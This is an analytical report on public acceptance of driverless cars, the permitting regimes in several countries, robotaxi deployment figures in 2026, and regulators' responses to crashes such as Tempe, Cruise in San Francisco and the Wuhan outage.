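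A person may expect a driverless car to be "safe enough for me to use" soon because she thinks the technology is improving fast, which is a matter of risk perception, or because she doesn't require it to be very safe, which is a matter of risk tolerance. A forecast in years does not separate the two.

A country with dangerous roads could also welcome driverless cars earlier without being more tolerant of risk. Suppose that switching to driverless cars would cut road deaths to 30 per million people a year in both China and South Korea. Given the actual death rates in the table, the cars would be 6.3 times as safe as human drivers in China and 2.8 times as safe in South Korea. If both publics required the cars to be four times as safe as human drivers, the Chinese public would accept them and the South Korean public would not. The cars would probably do worse on the more dangerous roads, because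 they would share them with the same speeding lorries, and this would narrow the gap. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026), most studies measure how risky people find the machines and neglect how risky they find the human drivers around them.

Other surveys fit the pattern poorly. The 2021 World Risk Poll asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether they would feel safe in a driverless car. CAR magazine's *Global survey shows people distrust self-driving cars* (2022) reports that only 27% said yes and that no country had a majority in favour. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that the share who would feel safe was highest in Denmark, which has some of the safest roads in the world, at 46%, followed by Afghanistan and the United Arab Emirates at 44%. In the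 Philippines 88% would not feel safe, and in Indonesia 86%, although both countries have heavy motorcycle traffic, which was associated with optimism in the study by Moody and colleagues. Indonesians are also among the most enthusiastic about AI in the Ipsos poll, so enthusiasm for AI does not reliably extend to driverless cars.

Attitudes to driverless cars also differ among rich countries with safe roads. *Understanding acceptance of autonomous vehicles in Japan, UK, and Germany* (2022) draws on surveys of 1,000 people in each country from 2017 and 2018. The Japanese were broadly positive, the British neutral and the Germans negative. Road deaths are low in all three countries, so something else must explain the difference.

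Newer work has not settled these disagreements. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, including China, and found that people want to use automated cars mainly if they find them useful and enjoyable and think others would approve. But the answers come from an earlier European project and concern cars in which the driver must take over on request. The analysis also pools all the countries instead of comparing them.

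### Why people demand more from machines

Most people think they drive better than average, which gives them a reason to reject a driverless car that is only slightly better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which implies a driver about three times as safe as average. Someone who believes this about themselves would consider a driverless car twice as safe as the average driver to be less safe than their own driving. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer driverless cars. Only 11% of respondents would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average human driver.

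The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents answered both questions on similar sliders from 0 to 100, and a person who favours high numbers will choose them both times. Shariff and colleagues therefore tried to change people's opinion of their own driving. In May 2018 they told half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Participants who were told this then placed themselves at about the 61st percentile of American drivers, compared with the 73rd for those who were not. They also required less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a driverless car, so overconfidence is probably not the main cause of strict demands on machines.

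Across the whole experiment, participants on average required a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver giving them a lift. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. A self-driving Uber test car had also killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months before the experiment, which may have affected the answers.

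People also tend to blame a machine more than a human for the same crash. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 participants six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Participants who read that the driver was a machine assigned more blame than those who read that it was human. A second experiment with 317 people gave the same overall result, although the gap was small and was inconclusive for simple driving situations. Participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, so higher expectations of machines do not explain the extra blame.

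Chinese participants also judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 259 Chinese participants about a vehicle that swerves to avoid another car, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants gave a driverless vehicle 6.73 for blame and a human driver 5.24. They felt equally bad about both crashes, so stronger emotion does not explain the difference. Chu and colleagues also cite American experiments in which people judged driverless cars more harshly. If the tendency is about as strong in both countries, it cannot explain why one would permit driverless cars before the other.

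The finding has exceptions. In three experiments reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as humans in similar roles. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that when a car has driver assistance, people mostly blame the human driver, even one who had little chance of preventing the crash. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias against driverless cars. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found it among 967 trial judges, who may one day decide how much a manufacturer pays.

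Lack of control is the oldest explanation for why people demand more safety from driverless cars, but no longer driving can't fully explain those demands. Since the 1970s, psychologists who study risk have found that people are less willing to accept a technology that seems new or uncontrollable. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 South Korean students to imagine riding in a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average human driver, driven either by a person or by a computer. The students were passengers in both cases, yet they rated the risk of the driverless taxi as less acceptable (4.71 versus 5.44 in China and 4.01 versus 4.57 in South Korea). A passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, which gives some control, but much less than driving does.

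The students also trusted the driverless taxi less, and this statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk. Fear did not, although it helped to explain why the Koreans were less willing to ride. This is a problem for the whole method, because the students had just read that the two taxis were equally safe and still trusted the driverless one's performance less. Perhaps they did not believe it. If people suspect that a driverless car's true death rate is three times the stated one, a required safety factor of 4.5 based on the stated rate is only 1.5 based on the rate they believe. They would then be sceptical about the evidence rather than intolerant of risk.

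Such scepticism can be reasonable. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* that the cars should be perhaps ten times as safe as the average human driver before regulators approve them, to allow for situations the developers never thought to simulate. A country with a trusted regulator and public crash data might therefore accept a smaller margin than another country, even if both publics were equally tolerant of risk.

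### What happens after a ride

Almost nobody in these studies had ridden in a driverless car, and people who have are much more comfortable with riding in one. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 40% of those who had taken a ride said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala (2026, *America meets the self-driving car*) surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 72% of riders and 21% of others would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

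A J.D. Power (2024) study found that 76% of riders were confident in driverless cars, against 20% of non-riders in the general population. Much of this gap may exist before the first ride, because people who distrust the cars don't hail them. F&I Magazine reports from the same study that 47% of riders gained trust from the experience, 51% already had a high level of trust and kept it, and 2% lost trust. Seeing the cars may also raise confidence, which was 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, though companies may have chosen cities where people were already receptive.

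Measuring the same people before and after a ride avoids most of this problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 first-time riders on a 15-kilometre trip through Guangzhou in commercial driverless taxis in late 2023. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). The riders were young, none of the trips went wrong, and two experimenters sat in the car with each rider. No comparison group took the same trip with a human driver.

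None of these studies measured what death rate riders would accept, so it is unclear whether the required safety factor falls after a ride. Trust could rise simply because the car seems less dangerous than people had imagined. One smooth trip also reveals little about the risk of a fatal crash, because fatal crashes are so rare that a ride with a mediocre human driver would almost always end safely too. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people judge robotaxis by good and bad rides and by stories about crashes, not by statistics. If so, a bad ride could reverse the trust gained from a good one.

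Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something goes wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in one were about as likely to want this as everyone else, and about as likely to think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

If riding in robotaxis does make people more accepting of them, a country with many robotaxis may have a tolerant public because it deployed them early. The argument that tolerant countries deploy sooner would then reverse cause and effect. Only attitudes measured before the cars arrived could show whether the tolerance came first.

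## How driverless cars get permission, and which countries deploy them fastest

A company that wants to carry passengers in driverless cars needs a legal vehicle, permission to operate it on public roads without a driver, and usually a licence to run a taxi service. Different bodies make these decisions in different countries, and public opinion influences some bodies more easily than others.

### The United States

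US federal law covers the vehicle. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, and none of them sets a level of skill for driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It can block a vehicle in advance only if the design breaks an existing standard, for example because the car has no steering wheel. The maker then needs an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has avoided needing an exemption by using cars with steering wheels.

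American states decide whether a car may drive without a human. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. For a deployment permit, a company must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Either agency can refuse permission, but cities have no such power. In August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials.

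Texas required much less than California. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars that met a few basic conditions and barred cities from regulating them. Since a 2025 law took effect, commercial services have also needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. To get it, a company must declare, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. California examines companies more closely, but both states rely heavily on the companies' own evidence, and neither sets a maximum rate of crashes or deaths.

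### China

In China, cities issue permits for driverless cars within limits set by the national ministries responsible for industry, policing and transport. The ministries' 2021 rules let cities authorise road tests and then trials with passengers. Before starting passenger trials, a company must have tested in the area for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres without breaking a traffic law or causing an accident. This is a low standard, since most human drivers go far more than 1,000 kilometres between accidents, and it leaves much to the judgement of city officials.

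Cities then relax the conditions in stages, typically letting the company move the safety driver out of the driving seat, then out of the car, and then charge fares. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines require the city government's consent for driverless taxis, restrict the taxis to designated areas, and call for at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

Chinese robotaxis can charge fares while still formally on trial. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng received a licence for "demonstration operations" in Guangzhou, which allows it to carry paying passengers. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this licence as the last major test before approval for commercial operations.

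In China, a city can refuse at any stage, and the national government can stop authorisations in every city at once. It did so in 2026 after robotaxis failed in Wuhan. Authorisations resumed in July after several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

### The European Union and Germany

The European Union uses type approval, in which one national authority approves a vehicle design in advance and its decision is valid in every member state. Regulation 2022/1426 extended this to driverless systems in 2022. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). As adopted, it also capped production at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

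The suggested limit implies a rough safety factor. At an average speed of 40 km/h, ten million hours of driving cover 400 million kilometres. Germany has about four road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, or one per 250 million. The required safety factor is 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6. At 25 km/h, a more typical speed in a busy city, it falls to 1. Both figures are well below the factor of 4 to 5 that respondents in China and South Korea required.

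A taxi service needs more than type approval. Under a 2021 German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must approve the vehicle, and state-level authorities must approve its operating area. The operator also needs a passenger transport licence and a qualified person who supervises the cars remotely and can switch them off. The law requires the system to obey traffic rules, put human life above property, and stop safely if it cannot continue.

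Germany was among the first countries to pass such a law and has allowed driverless cars in principle for five years, but Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) reports that projects there are still mostly tests or small pilots. The Chinese company Momenta and Uber opened a robotaxi trial to the public in Munich on 18 November 2026. Rides are free, and a safety officer is on board every trip. Waymo plans to open a Munich service by late 2027.

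Spain has moved on a different timetable under the same European rules. Its traffic directorate issued its first operating licence for a driverless passenger car to WeRide, a Chinese company, in September 2026. According to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026), the licence allows WeRide to deploy and test vehicles, and the company plans to start a commercial service in Madrid by the end of the year.

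### The United Kingdom and Japan

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to have government authorisation, which confirms that it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and requires a licensed operator if nobody in the car can take over.

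In Britain, a passenger service can run under a separate permit. If it resembles a taxi or minicab service, the government can issue the permit only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. In London, that authority is Transport for London. A British city can therefore stop a robotaxi service by objecting, which San Francisco could not do.

The government plans to bring the full system into force in late 2027, with passenger permits for pilot schemes available earlier. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began testing in London in July 2026 with safety operators on board. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Apollo Go and its partner Freenow plan to offer rides to the public from 2027.

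In Japan, the transport ministry approves the vehicle and the prefecture's public safety commission approves the driverless operation, under a traffic law amendment in force since April 2023. The ministry's guidelines say that an automated vehicle should not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury or death. This standard applies to each accident and does not compare total deaths with the number human drivers cause. The service must also benefit local residents, and the commission must ask the mayor's opinion before deciding. The first permit went to a low-speed service in the small town of Eiheiji in 2023.

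### How public opinion could reach the regulator

| Country | Elected officials | Local authorities | Independent unions | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Governors, state legislatures, Congress | Can object, seldom refuse | Yes | Juries can award large damages |
| China | No competitive elections | City governments issue permits | No | Judges answer to the Party |
| Germany | Federal and state governments | State authorities approve each area | Yes | Independent judges |
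| United Kingdom | Ministers and Parliament | Consent needed for taxi-like services | Yes | Independent judges |
| Japan | National government, mayors | Mayors give an opinion | Yes | Independent judges |

Elections give American voters some indirect influence over robotaxis. California's governor appoints the head of the motor vehicle department and the members of the CPUC, but few people choose a governor because of driverless cars. Organised groups have more reason to act. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, backed bills to require a human in heavy driverless lorries. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

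American juries can make a company pay after an accident. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in a car using driver assistance. The threat of such awards could make a company delay deployment even where the law allows it. In the other four countries judges normally decide civil damages, so the public's tendency to blame machines affects awards less directly, although trial judges show the same bias in experiments.

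Chinese officials do not face competitive elections, but they worry about unrest. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the transport authorities to restrict Apollo Go, saying that its cars were taking drivers' livelihoods. Apollo Go kept expanding despite the petition, though officials may respond to such complaints without saying so. A city government that issues permits can also slow a service by not letting it expand its area or fleet. Such pressure would leave less of a public record than a vote in San Francisco, so it is easy to underestimate.

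A robotaxi company needs customers in every country, but it doesn't need most of the public to like its cars. Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. If each customer took three rides that month, it had about half a million customers, equal to little more than 1% of Californians. A service can grow quickly in a nervous country as long as a willing minority uses it and the majority does not organise against it. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

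### Deployment in late 2026

The best ride figures come from California, where companies must report to the regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses these data to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The monthly total was a record, 50% higher than a year earlier. Openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought Waymo to 14 American cities. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15. The difference seems to be San José, which some lists treat as part of the San Francisco area.

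The other large operators publish different things, so the table gives the closest figure for each.

| Company | Rides or distance | Robotaxis | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,528,823 rides in California in September | At least 3,800 | 14 US cities |
| Apollo Go | About 34 million km in the third quarter | Over 1,000 in 2025 | "Footprint" of 30 cities, including tests |
| Pony.ai | Several thousand rides in Zagreb since April | 2,768 | Chinese cities including Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai; Zagreb |
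| WeRide | 21 rides per car per day in China | Over 2,300 | China, the Gulf, Singapore, Zurich |
| Tesla | One million unsupervised miles in total by September | 42 registered in Texas in June | Mainly Austin |

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays a Bloomberg breakdown of Waymo's fleet, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If these roughly 2,100 cars gave the California rides, each averaged about 24 rides a day. This is probably a slight overestimate because the fleet numbers are minimums.

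Waymo's cars seem to drive more than twice as far as Apollo Go's. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results, gives the distance for Apollo Go. The nearest comparable figure for Waymo is 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, or about 80 million kilometres, from El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Apollo Go had an unusually weak quarter, however. ITBear's *百度旗下萝卜快跑武汉“重启* (2026) reports that it resumed commercial service in Wuhan only in August, after a four-month suspension. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless Apollo Go rides for the third quarter of 2025, compared with Waymo's 4.08 million in California alone for the same quarter of 2026.

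Distance is also an imperfect measure of service, because a company can drive more autonomous miles without carrying more people. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drove 18% further but gave 3% fewer rides. Chinese companies' autonomous kilometres may also include tests with a safety operator in the car.

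Fleet sizes need similar care. Pony AI's whole fleet was 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to its third-quarter filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), but some of them may not yet carry passengers. WeRide's headline figure of about 4,100 vehicles, from its equivalent filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), includes driverless buses and road sweepers. Just over 2,300 are robotaxis, about 600 of them in the Middle East.

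WeRide's revenue gives reason to doubt that all its Chinese cars are busy. Its robotaxis brought in a little over 100 million yuan in the quarter, more than 90% of it from abroad, which leaves roughly 10 million yuan for China. WeRide reported in its filing that each car there completed 21 rides a day. At that rate, 1,000 cars would have given about 1.9 million rides over the quarter's 92 days, bringing in about five yuan per ride, or less than a dollar. Either fares were very low, WeRide counts only part of them as its own revenue, or far fewer than 1,000 cars were in regular paid service.

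City counts are the least comparable figures. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where it is only testing. WeRide says it is active in 13 countries, but 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) lists robotaxi services abroad only in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the canton of Zurich. Pony.ai's driverless rides in Zagreb, which began in September, are a trial for invited passengers.

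Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than its publicity suggests. Texas data showed 42 registered Tesla robotaxis in June 2026 and 577 from Waymo. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, reports that only about 20 of the Teslas were running without supervision, all in Austin, and that the company had withdrawn 158 cars from the San Francisco area. Those cars had safety drivers, so they were never driverless in the sense used here. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without human monitors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports a million unsupervised miles, a distance Waymo drives in about two days.

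China probably has more robotaxis than the United States, but the United States has far more per person. Pony.ai and WeRide together have about 4,400 robotaxis outside the Middle East, nearly all of them in China, and that count excludes Apollo Go's fleet. The United States has about 11 robotaxis per million people, while China would have fewer than five per million even if Apollo Go had 2,000 cars. American robotaxis also seem to be used more heavily, although China has no public ride data like California's to confirm this.

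The United Arab Emirates may have more robotaxis per person than either. It has about 11 million people, so if 400 of WeRide's Middle Eastern robotaxis are there, it has about 36 per million.

### Attitudes beside deployment

The attitude figures below are the share of people excited about AI minus the share nervous about it, from the 2026 Ipsos survey.

| Country | Excited minus nervous (points) | Driverless deployment |
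|---|---|---|
| China | +43 | Thousands of robotaxis |
| India | +16 | No commercial robotaxi service |
| Japan | +16 | Small local services |
| Singapore | +3 | Small robotaxi service |
| United States | −31 | Thousands of robotaxis |

China fits the argument that countries with risk-tolerant publics get driverless cars sooner. The United States contradicts the simple version of that argument, because it has one of the most nervous publics but also one of the two largest fleets. Japan's public is calm about AI, but the country has few driverless cars. Waymo plans to expand to Tokyo, so Japan may be slow to adopt the technology rather than closed to it.

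Public enthusiasm for AI in general can matter little when jobs are at stake. Surveys find such enthusiasm in India, but Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would put millions of drivers out of work. Indians may share his worry despite their excitement about AI, or they may disagree with him but not care enough to vote on it.

The Emirates fit the argument better, since people there are among the most likely to trust AI and to say they would feel safe in a driverless car. But Danes were slightly more likely to say they would feel safe, and Denmark has no fleet comparable to Abu Dhabi's. The Emirati government also wants to attract the industry and does not face competitive elections, so it might have adopted the same policy even if the public were less trusting.

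Surveys about driverless cars, rather than AI in general, don't support the argument in the American case either, since few Americans who have never ridden in one say they would be comfortable doing so.

### Other explanations

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. According to Hong, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. WeRide's adjusted loss for the same quarter was about $50 million. Few companies can lose money on Waymo's scale for years while they build depots and fleets, and those that can are mostly American or have the support of large Chinese technology companies. This would help explain why the United States has so many robotaxis despite its nervous public.

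Leading companies tend to start at home, where they know the roads and the officials. The United States has Waymo and China has several strong developers, while most robotaxi projects in Germany, Britain and Japan depend on foreign technology. A country can import the technology, as the Emirates did, but having a leading developer at home seems to give it a head start of several years, which could look like the effect of a tolerant public.

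Rules on maps and data protect the two leaders, China and the United States, from each other's competition. China restricts detailed mapping to licensed Chinese companies, so a foreign operator needs a local partner. An American rule adopted in January 2025 bars Chinese driving software from new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year. People in each country therefore cannot choose the other's robotaxis, even if they would accept the risk. In Germany, according to Gasgoo, European data protection law restricts how companies collect, store and export the images their cars record. Such rules slow companies down, but a company can comply with them, as Momenta did by building up local data centres and teams from 2021.

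Liability law explains less about where driverless cars are deployed than one might expect. Britain settled much of the question early, with a 2018 law under which the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany makes the keeper of the vehicle liable regardless of fault. The United States leaves most of the question to state law and juries, which is less predictable, yet it has far more robotaxis than either country. Driverless cars may even be cheaper to insure once they have a safety record. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver.

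Removing drivers saves more money where they are expensive. This fits the United States, and WeRide's accounts suggest the same, since the company earns most of its robotaxi revenue abroad even though most of its cars are in China. Pony AI also says it is focusing its European expansion on cities with high fares. But wages are high in Germany too, which is short of about 20,000 bus drivers, according to Gasgoo. High labour costs therefore give companies a reason to enter a market but don't ensure that they can enter it quickly.

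The power of local governments may explain some of the remaining differences. The San Francisco area now has Waymo's largest fleet, even though city officials opposed the expansion of robotaxis in 2023, because the decision belonged to the state. Regulators can thus be insulated from public opinion in a democracy as well as in China. If California had given its cities the veto that British licensing authorities have, the service might be much smaller, even with the same residents and cars.

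### What a handful of countries can show

Two countries account for most of the world's robotaxis, and their publics are near opposite ends of the Ipsos ranking, so a country can deploy driverless cars early without an enthusiastic public. Enthusiasm doesn't guarantee early deployment either, as India and Japan show.

The comparison cannot rule out that public tolerance affects deployment. The United States might have twice as many robotaxis if Americans were as relaxed about AI as the Chinese. There are at least five other plausible explanations and only about as many countries to compare, so a statistical model can fit every country perfectly and still be wrong about the causes. Deployment may also have changed public attitudes.

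American cities offer a better test, because the same companies operate in many of them under the same federal law. Boston and San Francisco are both rich cities that vote Democratic, but in 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, and Waymo has not opened there. If surveys had measured residents' risk tolerance before any company applied, researchers could check whether it predicted opening dates after allowing for state law, wages and market size. They would also have to allow for companies choosing places where they expected a welcome. Public tolerance could speed up deployment through that choice, without any regulator changing a rule.

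## How regulators respond when driverless cars fail

A government that has allowed driverless cars can stop them again after an accident. Responses to the main failures in the United States, Japan and China since 2018 do not match public tolerance of risk. If that tolerance decided how freely the cars may operate, a country with an enthusiastic public would react mildly to a failure and one with a nervous public would react harshly. In three of the failures, a human on board was supposed to supervise the vehicle, so these cases are weaker evidence about driverless cars.

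### Uber's move to Arizona and the death in Tempe

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit California required. The permit cost $150, and its holders had to report accidents and when a human took over from the software. Uber argued that it needed no permit because a safety driver sat in every car. A week after the launch, the state's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber put them on lorries to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey, who had told state agencies in 2015 to support such tests, welcomed the cars and criticised California for "more bureaucracy and more regulation".

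Uber engaged in regulatory arbitrage when it moved its self-driving tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were lighter. California kept its permit requirement, and Uber applied for and received a permit in March 2017, so the move did not start a race to the bottom. There is little sign that ordinary Arizonans were more willing to accept the risk than Californians. Arizona's governor wanted the industry and could let it in by executive order.

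On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

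After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber immediately stopped its tests in every city. Eight days after the death, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona, but not those of other companies. Waymo kept testing in the Phoenix suburbs and opened a paid service there in December 2018. Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh that month but never tested in Arizona again. Arizona did not change its rules, although the National Transportation Safety Board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

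If Uber had kept its tests in California, Herzberg might still have died, because California also allowed a single safety driver. But Uber would have had to disclose how often its drivers intervened. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to average 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies probably counted interventions differently, but a gap that large would have given officials a reason to ask questions.

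### Cruise loses its permits in California

In August 2023, California let Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, expand its paid service. Eight days later, the state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine. On 2 October, a car driven by a person hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

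The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It considered the cars an unreasonable risk and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety, because the company had not told officials about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise employees had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection but had not described the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in every state, and it never again carried passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

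Cruise's suspension did not extend to Waymo, which drove the same streets under the same laws and later expanded. Cruise's lack of candour may have hurt it more than the crash did, because a regulator that relies on companies' own evidence can hardly supervise a company it doesn't trust. A California law passed in 2024 lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but that law responded to a longer list of complaints and would not have prevented the dragging.

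### A slow collision in Tokyo

On 26 August 2021, an automated Toyota e-Palette bus hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. The bus had stopped, and an operator on board had restarted it. It was moving at roughly walking pace or less, but Kitazono's cuts and bruises kept him out of his event.

Toyota stopped all the buses the next day. Its president, Akio Toyoda, apologised and said that such vehicles were not yet realistic for ordinary roads. The buses returned on 31 August with more guides at crossings and more control for the operators. No regulator ordered a wider halt, and eight months later the Japanese parliament passed the amendment that permits driverless services.

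Operators in Japan have since suspended service after less serious incidents. In October 2023, a vehicle in Eiheiji's driverless service touched an unattended bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service did not resume until March 2024. Relatively few Japanese people are nervous about AI, so public anxiety probably does not explain this caution. The service had little to lose by waiting because it carried few people and had no competitor.

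### Three deaths under driver assistance in China

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance on an expressway in Anhui province. The system warned of an obstacle where roadworks had closed the lane. The driver took control, but within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing the three students inside.

China's industry ministry called in carmakers on 16 April and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished features on customers. Xiaomi kept selling the SU7, and no authority disabled its driver-assistance function. In September 2025 the company recalled about 117,000 of the cars for a software update. The ministry also drafted a mandatory standard for driver assistance, covering matters such as data recording and user training. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory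 standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law treated the SU7's driver as the person in charge, but the ministry still imposed new duties on every carmaker, without stopping any of them.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

The failure of Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan a year later led to much wider restrictions. Police began to receive reports of stationary robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. The cars had stopped in moving traffic on main roads and elevated expressways, and other vehicles ran into some of them. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm*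 (2026) cites evidence of at least three accidents. The police said nobody was injured.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Customer service did not answer, and about half an hour passed before an automated voice said there was a "network issue". His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. According to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Apollo Go offered him that ride and another for free, plus two 20-yuan vouchers.

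Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. In that case, each car probably carried out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a pre-set response to a fault, by stopping where it was. ETNews's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) cites the technology site 36Kr and other Chinese media as arguing that stopping can be right for one car but endangers a city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. Pulling over is not always safe either, since the Cruise car in San Francisco did so with a woman underneath it.

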